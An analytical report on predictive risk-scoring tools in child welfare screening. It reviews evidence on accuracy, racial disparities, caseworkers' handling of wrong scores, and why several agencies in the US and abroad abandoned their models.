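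Much of the narrowing in the racial gap also seems to have come from investigating more high-risk White families, rather than fewer Black families. This change is fairer if investigations protect children, but parents who see an investigation as a harm have less reason to welcome it.

According to AP, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that in its first years the tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for a "mandatory" investigation, and the ACLU's audit found a similar pattern in a later version. These findings are compatible with the narrower gap because the critics compared how often the tool flagged Black and White children, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff decisions before and after its introduction. A tool can flag Black families more often and still reduce the disparity in investigations if staff without the tool treated families with the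 same score more unequally.

The estimate for removals uses CPS referrals, the kind that allege abuse, as a control group. State law requires the county to investigate all of them, so the tool cannot change which of those families receive a visit. Anything else that narrowed the racial gap in removals, such as a new foster care policy, should have had the same effect on CPS referrals. Between 2015 and 2019, the gap in removals within three months of a referral fell by about 0.1 points among CPS referrals and 1.8 points among GPS referrals. The difference of 1.7 points is the estimated effect of the tool, equal to 48 percent of the earlier GPS gap of 3.5 points.

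The estimate is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to no reduction, so it is statistically significant only by the looser 10 percent standard. A before-and-after comparison over the longer period gave a similar, more precise estimate of 1.9 points, but it had no control group. Investigators never see the score, so any effect must come from which families screeners send them to visit.

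### Errors measured by removals

The claim that the Allegheny tool also made decisions more accurate depends on what counts as an error. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a false negative when staff screen out a referral and a child named on it enters foster care within six months. They define false positives in two ways, as investigations that no removal follows within six months and as investigations that do not substantiate any allegation. These are their figures for GPS referrals:

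| Share of referrals (percent) | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 1.50 | 1.17 | 3.02 | 2.70 |
| False positives (no removal) | 37.0 | 35.6 | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| False positives (nothing substantiated) | 21.7 | 17.8 | 24.8 | 20.2 |

Every rate fell. A general trend does not explain the improvement, because both kinds of false positive became more common over the same period among CPS referrals, which the tool does not affect.

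But these rates, like removal itself, are an imperfect proxy for harm. They miss abuse that nobody reports, and they count mistaken removals together with those that protected a child. The researchers concede that some removals are mistaken but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed the number.

Measuring errors by removals is also somewhat circular. The model predicts removals, so if staff follow it more closely, errors defined by removal should fall, whether or not children are any safer. The Colorado hospital records are therefore especially important, because they are the only outcome in any of these evaluations that does not depend on a decision by the agency or a report to it.

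False positives, measured by removal, rose among the highest-scoring referrals because the default led to more investigations of families whose children stayed at home. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that many of these families may have benefited from services. Whether they did depends on how often investigations lead to services, which the county's own evaluators examined.

### The evaluations the county commissioned

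Allegheny County commissioned two evaluations from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University. Their evaluation of the original tool, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), compared about 31,000 children referred before its launch with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince counted a decision to screen in a child as accurate if the investigation led to further action, such as services, or if someone referred the child again within 60 days. By this measure accuracy improved, but part of the gain then faded. It faded faster for Black children, for whom accuracy did not improve significantly overall.

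Decisions to screen out children may have become slightly less accurate, with a decision counted as accurate if nobody referred the child again within 60 days. Most of the decline was among children aged 4 to 6, and the tool may not have caused it. When the county introduced the tool, it also stopped requiring a home visit before screening out children of that age.

These results differ from the later disparity study on two points. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in how consistently 11 experienced screeners made decisions, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less among 29 screeners after the launch. The larger group included people with as few as 20 referrals in each period, and a gap calculated from 20 referrals is mostly noise. The second and more important difference concerns the trend before the launch. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince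 found that the share of children screened in had been falling, fastest for Black children, and that the tool largely halted the fall. If that trend would have continued, the racial gap might have narrowed without the tool. The disparity study used a longer run of earlier years and found no such trend in the gap. Nobody can observe what would have happened after 2016 without the tool, so the size of its effect on fairness depends on which baseline is right.

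The second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared the same earlier period with about 20,000 children referred between October 2019 and March 2021, when the county was using a later version of the tool. Over 180 days of follow-up, the chance of a new referral fell by 1.2 percentage points for children screened in and by 1.4 points for those screened out, so this time there was no sign that screening out had become less safe. Removals fell by 2.7 points after GPS investigations, but they also fell by 1.5 points after CPS investigations, so at most about 1.2 points of the GPS decline looks specific to the referrals that the tool affects.

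The evaluators warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of the COVID-19 pandemic, which covered most of the later period, or of other policy changes the county had made since 2016. They also found that the share of investigated families whom the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points. The share also fell after CPS referrals, so other policies probably account for at least part of the drop. The drop still weakens the argument that high scores benefit families by bringing them help. Dare and Gambrill relied on that argument in their ethical review when they judged the tool's racial disparities tolerable.

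Allegheny County has described the evidence more favourably than the researchers have. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that racial differences had generally narrowed but not disappeared, and that some differences in later outcomes had widened. In its account of their work, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's Department of Human Services lists "100% of gap eliminated" for removals, without marking the result as statistically significant. It also marks the halving of the investigation gap in Colorado as significant, although Grimon and Mills no longer do so in the 2025 version of their paper.

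Another county page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, reports that the gap fell by 83 percent for investigations of the highest-risk referrals and by 73 percent for removals. Rittenhouse and colleagues published corresponding figures of 65 and 48 percent in 2026. The two removal figures are not strictly comparable, because the county's covers only investigated referrals, but anyone relying on the county's pages would overestimate how much the gap narrowed.

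### Scores used during investigations

Tools that agencies use later in a case have produced less favourable results. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examines 121 counties in eight states where investigators receive a score during an investigation. The most widely used of these tools, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, estimates the chance of another official maltreatment finding within 12 months. When the score is above 50 percent, the caseworker usually goes through the evidence again and a supervisor reviews the file.

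Eiermann matched more than a million investigations from before and after the counties adopted such tools. Investigators confirmed maltreatment about 1 percent less often afterwards. Confirmations fell among Black and Hispanic children and among children at relatively low risk, but did not change significantly among White children. They rose among high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. The tools did not reduce the chance that investigators later confirmed maltreatment again, although preventing repeated maltreatment is one of their purposes. Effects varied by county.

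Later researchers cite a 2022 single-jurisdiction study by Parker and colleagues as similarly unfavourable, because it points to increased surveillance of low-income families.

The rise among high-risk children could mean that the extra review uncovered abuse that investigators used to miss, or that a flag made them more likely to interpret ambiguous signs as abuse. Eiermann measured the agencies' findings, not injuries, and doesn't claim to know which explanation is right. The same problem affects the result on repeat maltreatment, since an agency that watches flagged families more closely may confirm more maltreatment even if less occurs. These results are therefore good evidence that the tools shift official attention towards poor families, but weaker evidence that they fail to protect children.

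Showing risk scores to investigators differs from using them in screening, because investigators then know the score while judging the evidence against a parent. Allegheny County's rules prevent this. Eiermann cites an estimate that investigators' decisions account for 81 percent of the unwarranted racial disparity in foster care placements, and screening for the other 19 percent. On that estimate, even a perfectly fair screening tool would leave most of the disparity in place.

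### How independent the evidence is

Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who wrote the 2026 Allegheny study with Katherine Rittenhouse, built the tool it evaluates. They disclose this, along with their continuing work for the county and their interests in a data analytics company. Neither Grimon nor Mills built the Colorado tool, but their trial was part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein led. The developers' research centre also supplied the scores and the record of each household's group. Because of a coding error on the developers' side, a small number of families were not assigned fully at random, and the researchers had to correct for this.

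These results still deserve consideration. Developers are often the only people with both the data and the agency's cooperation, and the Colorado injury records came from the state's hospital association, which had no stake in the tool. But analysing a tool involves many small choices, and outsiders might make different ones from the researchers who helped to design it.

Independent studies exist, but they do not repeat the main findings. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince did not build the Allegheny tool, but they worked for the county that runs it. Eiermann tested other tools at another stage. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran a separate trial of a similar screening tool that randomly assigned which teams could see scores on which days. A team could therefore see a family's score for one report but not for the next, which makes longer-term effects hard to study.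 Grimon and Mills describe the use of hospital records as a contribution of their own trial. A second trial that tracked children through hospital records, run in a county with many more Black families by a team that had no part in building the tool, would be more informative than another analysis of the Allegheny data.

### A good average and a wrong score

Suppose the Colorado estimate is exactly right, and 1,000 children would have 210 hospital visits for injury without the score and 150 with it. The score may have prevented 60 hospital visits and caused none. Or it may have prevented 100 and led to 40 others, because a low score reassured a team about a child who needed a home visit. Either way, hospital visits fall by 29 percent. Nobody can tell from the trial which happened, because nobody can see what would have happened to the same child in the other group.

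The trial also did not measure the harm to parents from using the score. Teams investigated about as many families with the score as without it, but the score changed which ones. They investigated some parents they would otherwise have left alone, and some of those investigations were unnecessary.

Some risk scores are wrong because the records behind them are wrong. If a county's database confuses a father with another man, his children's score will be wrong each time someone reports the family, even if the tool performs well on average. The screening team has no particular reason to suspect the mistake, and the father, who would spot it at once, does not see the record.

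These evaluations compared decisions made with a score to decisions made without one. No county tried a version in which families could check the records behind the score and have mistakes corrected, so the evaluations don't show whether that would help. The average benefit is a reason to consider using a score, but it is no argument against letting families correct the records. A tool that prevents injuries while using some false records might prevent more with accurate ones.

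## Do caseworkers catch a risk score that is wrong?

Having a person make the decision, which is agencies' usual answer to worries about wrong scores, protects families only if staff reject wrong scores more readily than right ones. In Allegheny County, call screeners can always treat the score as one part of a wider judgement of risk, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024). For more than a year after the tool's launch, a fault gave them some wrong scores. Staff made up for many of the errors, probably because they could still look up the correct records. They have much less chance of catching an error in the records themselves.

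### Following a score too readily, or ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available information shows that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms. A screener makes an error of commission by investigating a family because of a mistakenly high score, and an error of omission by overlooking a child in danger because the score was low. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, where it is made worse by complex tasks and time pressure, which are also common in child protection screening.

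The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes may ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are. This occurs mostly in forecasting tasks, such as predicting sales or whether a defendant will return to court, and a risk score is also a forecast. A screener who ignores every score avoids being misled by wrong ones but also loses the help of accurate ones. Frequent disagreement with a tool therefore doesn't by itself show that staff are reviewing its scores carefully.

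### When Allegheny's scores were wrong

The Allegheny tool produced wrong risk scores between August 2016 and December 2017, according to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022). Some of its searches of the county's databases wrongly returned zero, so the model calculated the score as if certain events had never happened. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct figure, but some were far too low or too high.

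De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their analysis covers 11,802 referrals on which staff had a real choice. A "correct" score here means only that the software calculated it properly, and its prediction about the family could still be wrong.

At the time, the tool labelled a referral "mandatory" if any child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. Staff investigated 66 percent of all referrals with this label and 57 percent of those labelled by mistake, so they were somewhat more likely to screen out a referral when the label was wrong. The allegations surely justified investigating some of the mislabelled families, since staff investigated about 45 percent of all referrals both before and after the launch.

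Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30 percent of the rest. More than half of the investigated families in the first group later received services, compared with 15 percent in the second, so staff seem to have picked out families with real problems. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, a referral that should have been labeled mandatory was as likely to be investigated as one that had the label. Outside the top band, however, staff treated scores that were too high much like correct ones, so human review in this period protected parents from wrong scores less well than it protected children.

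De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records was a key reason for these results. If the software had missed a family's earlier referrals, a screener could still see them in the case system. Many screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers could not test either explanation because they were studying past decisions.

The results do not prove that staff noticed errors in the scores. A screener who decides from the case file will tend to agree with the correct score, whatever number is on the screen. Before the tool's launch, staff investigated 58 percent of the referrals whose correct score fell in the mandatory band. Afterwards, they investigated 71 percent. After the launch, the rate hardly varied with the displayed score, so the score itself cannot explain the whole increase. The tool's arrival may have made staff look more closely at family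 histories.

Screeners also don't seem to have identified the fault behind the wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have found it if the screen had listed the records used in the calculation. But they also warn that staff might have trusted such a list and stopped opening the original records.

### Staff compared with the score alone

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions Allegheny County staff made between 2016 and 2018 with a hypothetical policy that let the score decide, under which every child who scored 15 or more would be investigated. The gap between the shares of Black and White children investigated was 9 percentage points with staff deciding, and would have been 20 points under the policy.

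The county then told the researchers about errors in the data, including identity numbers that mixed up different children, and sent them a new file. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The gap was now 17.9 points under the imagined policy and 7.1 points under staff decisions, so the main finding still held. However, the score alone had been more accurate than staff in the original data, by 51.0 to 46.5 percent, while staff were slightly more accurate in the new data, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent. The researchers no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

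The tool's developers and the county could object that they never meant the tool to act alone. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it was designed to "augment the human decision". The comparison with the imagined policy is also unflattering to the tool. In the corrected data, the county would have investigated 58 percent of children under that policy, noticeably more than staff did, which may explain part of the wider gap. If the county had investigated only the children in the mandatory band, the gap would have been 11.7 points.

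Staff using the tool also did little better than staff did before it was introduced, when the gap in the same data was 7.8 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who studied more years and counted referrals instead of children, found a clearer improvement. At most, Cheng's team can conclude from the corrected figures that staff kept the gap about the same while using a score that would have widened it on its own.

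That is still a reason to take human review seriously. If a tool is acceptable only because staff often disagree with it, the agency has to make it easy for them to disagree. Some critics also fear that a county short of money might one day automate the decision, and the comparison gives some idea of the effects that could have.

Cheng and colleagues also watched staff disagree with the tool, sometimes because they knew something specific that counted against the score. In one referral the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in an investigation. In another, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool labelled the referral low-risk, but the caseworker planned to override it because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

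### What screeners know about the tool

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same visits to the county's hotline office in July 2021. The team interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them work. One screener described a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of a child's father. The screener knew the father was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff overrode the score.

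Screeners knew a lot about the families but very little about the model, because the county feared that they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted if it told them more. They tried to work out how the model behaved by betting on what a score would be, or by recalculating it without one relative to see what changed. Some of their conclusions were right. Others were too simple, such as the belief that more people on a referral always meant a higher score, when a larger number of children lowered it.

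One supervisor ran the tool several times on what looked like the same information and saw the score drop from 14 to 7. The supervisor noticed the kind of anomaly that human review is supposed to catch, but could not tell whether it was a fault or the effect of a change in some record.

Some staff felt pressure not to disagree with the scores too often. Analysts held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label, and some screeners and supervisors admitted that they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgement. Staff also had to write an explanation for each override, which they found tedious. When they used these explanations to report a score that looked wrong, they often got a reply defending the score, and some gave up.

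These workers doubted the score and followed it anyway, which is different from automation bias. Warning them about automation bias would not help. The county would have to change how it treats overrides, for example by investigating them as possible errors in the tool instead of counting them as lapses by staff.

The evidence on pressure comes from a few interviews, and nobody has counted how many decisions the pressure changed. Staff turnover is another reason to doubt that the reassuring results from 2016 and 2017 still apply. By 2021, five of the 13 workers had never done their current job without the tool. If experience of working unaided helped earlier staff correct for wrong scores, that protection weakens as they leave.

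### How teams explain a score away

Teams in Douglas County, Colorado, had more freedom to ignore the score. Eiermann and colleagues studied transcripts of 41 screening meetings, covering 207 referrals, soon after the county introduced its tool. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the scores. These teams discussed each referral and reached a view before looking at the score, then made a final decision.

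The researchers found only two referrals in which the score changed the outcome. In one, a team had planned to screen out an unclear allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to alert colleagues who were already looking into an earlier referral about the same child. Both changes favoured more investigation. Across the whole sample, the researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions, but 207 referrals, only some with a visible score, are too few to rule out a modest effect.

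Teams found scores in the middle of the range useless. One caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed what share of children with each score were later removed from home. This might have helped, but the teams did not discuss it.

When an extreme score contradicted caseworkers' own judgment, they usually found a reason to discount it. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the family's problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Other caseworkers thought the model put too much weight on alcohol, or used the history of a parent the child did not stay with overnight. These are sensible objections to a model that leaves out the current allegation.

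But some of their explanations were wrong. The teams could see parents' criminal records and wrongly assumed that the model used them too. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only history on file was a single drink-driving charge, but that charge was not in the model's data. When everyone in the meeting accepts an explanation like this, they may not look for the real reason for the score.

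The researchers never saw a team question a score it agreed with. If a team wrongly thinks a child is safe and the score is too low, the team will probably take the score as confirmation and move on. Human review then makes the mistake harder to catch, because two apparently independent judgements agree.

These meetings took place early in the tool's use, and the teams knew that researchers were recording them. The fall in injuries that Grimon and Mills found suggests that an advisory score can still do good without overturning many decisions. Staff elsewhere have also responded more strongly to extreme scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors overseeing investigations received a score with the usual records. Foster care placements and services increased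 for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and fewer children were referred again. This is evidence that the score helped on average, but it also means that a mistaken top score could contribute to a child's removal.

### Why the effects fade

Haim and Vaithianathan studied another county, where a technical limitation let teams see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. Their data contain about 130,000 observations from October 2020 to September 2023, each for one child on one referral. The tool went live in December 2021. If morning and afternoon teams were otherwise alike, a difference between their decisions should be due to seeing the score.

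Using the score had small effects. Teams that used it investigated fewer low-risk referrals and gave some low-risk families an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. In the analysis with the most controls, using the score reduced investigations by about nine percentage points in the second-lowest of five risk bands and by about two points in the lowest, where the reduction could be due to chance. The overall number of investigations did not fall.

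Even these results are uncertain. The main calculations use only 6,845 of the observations, and they compare teams that chose to open the score with teams that chose not to. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, but the county had no reliable record of which session handled each earlier referral, so nobody can check whether the two already differed. An appendix uses about 22,800 observations to compare referrals with and without an available score. The clearest effect there is on high-risk referrals, which staff investigated more often, relative to those in the lowest band, when a score was available. This fits poorly with the paper's main conclusion that the tool affected only low-risk referrals.

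Haim and Vaithianathan also compared referrals just above and just below the cut-offs between risk bands. These families had almost the same predicted risk, but the screen gave them different labels and colours. At most cut-offs the labels and colours made no difference, but teams investigated more often when the colour changed from orange to red. If this result is right, teams investigated some families because a tiny difference in predicted risk changed the colour on the screen.

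The tool's effects faded over time, even though teams opened the score more often. The teams may have stopped taking the score seriously or learned to judge referrals as the model did. The model may also have become less accurate after the pandemic. The data cannot show which explanation is right.

Haim and Vaithianathan argue that an advisory score may have no effect, but giving it more influence requires a rule. They suggest that agencies could investigate high-scoring referrals by default and let teams override this if they give reasons. Allegheny County already does something similar, and its screeners' accounts show that a rule making staff take correct scores more seriously also makes it harder for them to reject wrong ones. Haim and Vaithianathan expect team discussion to limit this problem, but the Douglas County transcripts suggest that a team can be just as uncritical of a score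 it agrees with.

### What staff can check

Staff are best at catching a wrong score when it conflicts with something they know or can look up. In 2016 and 2017, Allegheny's software missed events that screeners could still read about in the case system. The screener who knew that the father was in jail had information the model lacked. Similarly, a caseworker can check an AI-written note of a home visit against their own memory, at least while they still remember the visit well.

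A false record is much harder to catch. If a father's file contains another man's jail booking, the software can work properly and still produce a wrong score. Checking the file helped staff make up for the earlier fault, but here a screener who doubts the score and checks the file will find the booking, which seems to confirm the score. A supervisor who checks the file will see the same booking.

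Missing records cause similar trouble. Cheng and colleagues describe a referral about a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist for five years. The dental office had known for years that he was missing appointments but had not reported it, and the caseworker believed this was because he was White. Until someone else made a referral, neither a screener nor a model could have found any record of the neglect. Staff could make a general allowance for services the records leave out, such as private therapy, but they could not know what was missing from a particular family's file.

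Small errors are also hard for screeners to spot. They can't tell from the facts about a family that its score should be 15 instead of 18, yet in Allegheny County that difference can trigger an investigation by default. Later events rarely show whether a score was wrong, because a child with a high score may stay safely at home even if the prediction was reasonable. Screeners also don't usually learn what happened.

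An agency can catch some of these errors without relying on its screeners. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the Allegheny fault by recalculating old scores and comparing them with what staff had seen. A county could do this every week and would probably find a similar fault long before 16 months had passed. But recalculating a score from a false record gives the same wrong score, so to find that mistake, someone has to show the record to the person it describes.

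## What happened to other child protection risk models?

Allegheny County kept its screening tool, but several other agencies dropped theirs, some after a trial and some after years of use. The models in Illinois and Los Angeles were meant to predict events much rarer than removal, such as a child's death or serious injury. With events this rare, even a good model will be wrong about most of the children it flags, so much depends on what staff then do to the family.

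### A good model with mostly wrong flags

Suppose an agency receives referrals about 10,000 children, of whom 100 will suffer severe harm. A model correctly flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900, which is 495 children. Of the 575 children it flags, 86 percent are false positives. It also misses 20 of the children who will suffer severe harm.

The flags are still useful, because about one in seven of the flagged children will suffer severe harm, compared with one in 100 of all the referred children. If a supervisor spends an hour rereading each flagged file, the work will take 575 hours and cover 80 of the 100 children who will suffer severe harm. That seems a reasonable use of staff time, provided the supervisor doesn't treat the flag as evidence against the parents.

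If each flag leads to an investigation, however, mistaken predictions put 495 families through one. If each flag led to a removal, the agency would needlessly take about six children from home for every child it protected. Nobody could justify that, even though the model and its error rates are the same in all three cases.

Improving the model helps less than one might expect. A model that still finds 80 children could wrongly flag only 80 of the 9,900, or 0.8 percent, if half of its flags are to be right. None of the models below came close to that for severe harm.

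### Near-certain predictions in Illinois

The Illinois Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) used Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool from the non-profit Eckerd Connects, to find children in urgent danger among those reported to its hotline. The department said the tool rated a child's risk of being killed or severely injured within two years. According to Chicago Tribune reporting quoted in Capitol Fax's *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (2017), the tool gave more than 4,100 children a probability of 90 percent or higher, and gave 369 children, all under nine, a probability of 100 percent.

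Taken literally, these scores meant that at least about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would die or suffer serious injury within two years, including all 369. The developer, Eckerd Connects, later said in its *Response to Chicago Tribune story* that the scores showed how closely a child's case matched past cases of abused children, and that the wording on the department's computer system had been confusing. Eckerd corrected the wording once someone pointed out the problem.

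Even if most children who died of abuse had young parents and several earlier referrals, so did a great many children who came to no harm. A case can match the past deaths almost perfectly while the child's chance of dying remains tiny. Caseworkers who saw "100 percent" had no way of knowing this. The number of alerts also overwhelmed them. Eckerd Connects recommended that only experienced staff trained on the model, not frontline caseworkers, should use its results.

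The tool also gave little warning before several children died in high-profile cases. In December 2017 the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 programme. Walker said it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017).

Eckerd Connects blamed the state's records, saying the department had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied. The department then set out to change how it indexed and linked investigations, which lends this explanation some support. A model can't count an earlier investigation that nobody has linked to the child. Better records might have helped the model find some of the children it missed, but it would still have measured similarity rather than the probability of death.

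The department also considered asking for a change in the law so that it could keep records of unproven allegations. This would give staff and any future model a longer history to work from, but more of that history would be unproven.

### Los Angeles tried twice

Los Angeles County tested its first model, Project AURA, on old records. The software company SAS developed AURA to identify referred children who would suffer severe maltreatment. SAS scored past reports and then looked up what had happened to the families. The Chronicle of Social Change's *Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM* argued for the model. The existing checklist, Structured Decision Making, relied on what a social worker typed in, whereas AURA could draw on other databases. According to a critical column in WitnessLA, the county never used AURA on a live case.

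The pilot ended in October 2014. AURA had correctly flagged 171 cases and wrongly flagged 3,829, so about 4 percent of its flags were right. These figures come from *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety* (Nash, 2017), a report to the county's governing board by Michael Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection. Nash thought so many false positives could overwhelm the department. He also objected that SAS kept its formula secret, so nobody could tell what determined a score. The county dropped the project.

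AURA's supporters described the same test very differently. According to the blog Fostering Reform (2016), flagging the top 10 percent of referrals would have identified 76 percent of the cases in which a serious event followed within six months, and flagging the top 20 percent would have identified 83 percent. These figures don't contradict Nash's, because a model can flag most of the serious cases and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. But the blog went too far in counting the identified children as saved, because a flag protects a child only if the agency then does something useful.

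The case behind Nash's report shows how an agency can fail to act on a correct warning. An 11-year-old boy died in August 2016, allegedly from abuse or neglect by his mother. The county had investigated the family four times during his life. Each time, the checklist rated the family at high risk of another referral, and investigators found the allegations unfounded or inconclusive. Nash concluded that the checklist seemed to have been right, and asked what the department had done in response.

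Nash's office also examined county data on investigated referrals of children who later died, nearly died or suffered another critical incident. Among children the checklist rated as high or very high risk, the department opened a case for 304 of 471 when investigators had substantiated the allegation, but for only 5 of 167 when they had not. Because the analysis covered only cases that ended badly, it can't show how many similar warnings were false. But it suggests that staff gave little weight to a high score unless they had also substantiated the current allegation, and a more accurate score would not have changed that by itself.

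The county launched a second model in August 2021. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it uses 292 variables to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years of an investigation. In tests, 56.9 percent of the tenth of children ranked at highest risk entered foster care within that time, compared with 8 percent of the other investigated children. More than half of the model's flags were therefore correct, largely because removal is much more common than the tragedies AURA was meant to predict.

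The model's AUC of 0.83 measures only how well it ranks children. The report wrongly interprets this figure to mean that the model classified 83 percent of test cases correctly.

The county uses the score after staff have decided to investigate a referral. If the score is in the top tenth and the referral involves a child aged 10 or younger, a supervisor follows the investigation more closely. The county first tried this in three offices. In the months after high-risk investigations there, the rate of deaths and near-deaths was 23 percent lower than after equally high-risk investigations in other offices, a statistically significant difference. Families in the pilot offices also received more services on average, such as contacts with staff.

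This evidence is encouraging and concerns the outcome that agencies most want to prevent. It is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial because the pilot offices may have differed from the others in ways the comparison missed. The account also comes from the model's developers. Closer supervision might have worked equally well for families chosen in some other way. The county has since extended the scheme to all its regional offices, adding the last one in June 2026.

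In July 2025, three offices also began using low scores to find investigations that might be unnecessary. The system flags a referral only if its score is in the lower half of the risk range, staff have five days to respond, and it meets several other conditions, such as containing no current allegation of physical or sexual abuse. Staff then decide whether to close it. In the first five months, 58 percent of 2,005 investigations had a low enough score, but only 19 percent met all the conditions.

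These conditions were necessary but not sufficient. All three offices found that the system sometimes flagged neglect referrals that clearly needed an investigation, given what the caller had described. The model scored these families low because they usually had little history with the agency. An earlier review had found a similar problem. Reviewers examined 40 referrals of Black children that staff had investigated despite low scores, expecting that some investigations might have been unnecessary. They judged the referrals appropriate to investigate because many of the families needed follow-up and services. Many of the referrals involved domestic violence.

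### Oregon and California stopped over race

Oregon began using its Safety at Screening tool in 2018 to help hotline workers decide which families to investigate. Allegheny's tool inspired it, according to Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse* (2022). Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Research Brief* explains that the tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home over the next two years, and whether the child would be named in a report the agency assigned for investigation during that time.

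The second prediction was a particularly poor proxy for harm because hotline staff help decide whether a report is investigated. The model was therefore learning to predict later decisions by the people it was meant to help.

Oregon had tried to address some objections to Allegheny's design. It used only the agency's own child welfare data, leaving out records from other public services, and added a "fairness correction" intended to reduce racial bias, according to Techdirt's *Oregon State Officials Dump AI Tool Used To Initiate Child Welfare Investigations*. But internal data are not neutral, because they still contain every earlier decision to report or investigate a family.

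In May 2022, the department told staff that they would stop using the tool at the end of June. PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (2022) reported that officials expected the replacement process to produce better and more racially equitable decisions. The announcement came weeks after the Associated Press reported that Allegheny's tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children. But a department spokesman gave reporters a more technical reason, that the tool couldn't be used with the new screening process and would "no longer be necessary". New Hampshire Public Radio (2022) reported that he declined to give further detail.

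Oregon's decision is weak evidence that its tool was biased, though it is often cited as proof. The published criticism concerned a county's model rather than Oregon's, and the department did not explain what its own "extensive analysis" had found. The evidence from California is clearer. Starting in 2016, the state spent three years piloting a tool to pick out the highest-risk hotline calls. A state report concluded that the tool would not make children safer and could increase racial bias, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025).

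### Trials and proposals in other countries

Hackney council in London wanted to identify families who might need support before anyone referred them. Its Early Help Profiling System, built by the company Xantura, combined records such as school attendance and rent arrears and alerted staff to these families. The council abandoned the system in 2019, saying that data problems had kept it from producing useful enough results.

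The research centre What Works for Children's Social Care soon ran a more systematic test in England. It built models with four local authorities and published the results in 2020 as *Machine Learning in Children's Services*. The researchers tried to predict events such as a case escalating, and some of their models also analysed the text of social workers' reports. None of the models reached the level of accuracy that the researchers had set in advance as the standard for success. On average, the models were wrong about six in ten of the children they flagged and missed four in five of the children at risk.

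Adding social workers' written reports was not enough to make these models perform well, although people often suggest it when a model based on databases performs poorly. Larger datasets might produce better models, so these results don't prove that prediction is impossible in England.

New Zealand stopped a model before anyone could test it on new families. Before the Allegheny project, Rhema Vaithianathan had led New Zealand research on predicting maltreatment from benefit and child protection records. Officials then proposed to score about 60,000 newborns and wait two years to see which came to harm. Anne Tolley, the responsible minister, rejected the proposal in 2015, writing on it that the children were not lab rats.

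The officials had a scientific reason for waiting. If social workers had helped the high-scoring families, nobody could have told whether a child stayed safe because of the help or because the prediction was wrong. But the design required the state to identify babies it believed to be in danger and give them no extra help. Testing a model on old records, as Los Angeles did with AURA, avoids this problem but cannot show how well the model would work on future families.

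The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe planned to identify vulnerable children by adding up points for their parents' circumstances. A parent's mental illness counted for 3,000 points, a missed doctor's appointment for 1,000, unemployment for 500 and a missed dental appointment for 300. The plan depended on combining records that Danish law kept apart, and it collapsed after public opposition in 2018 and 2019, mostly over surveillance. It would have checked families whom nobody had reported, so serious harm would have been even rarer among the children it assessed than among referred children.

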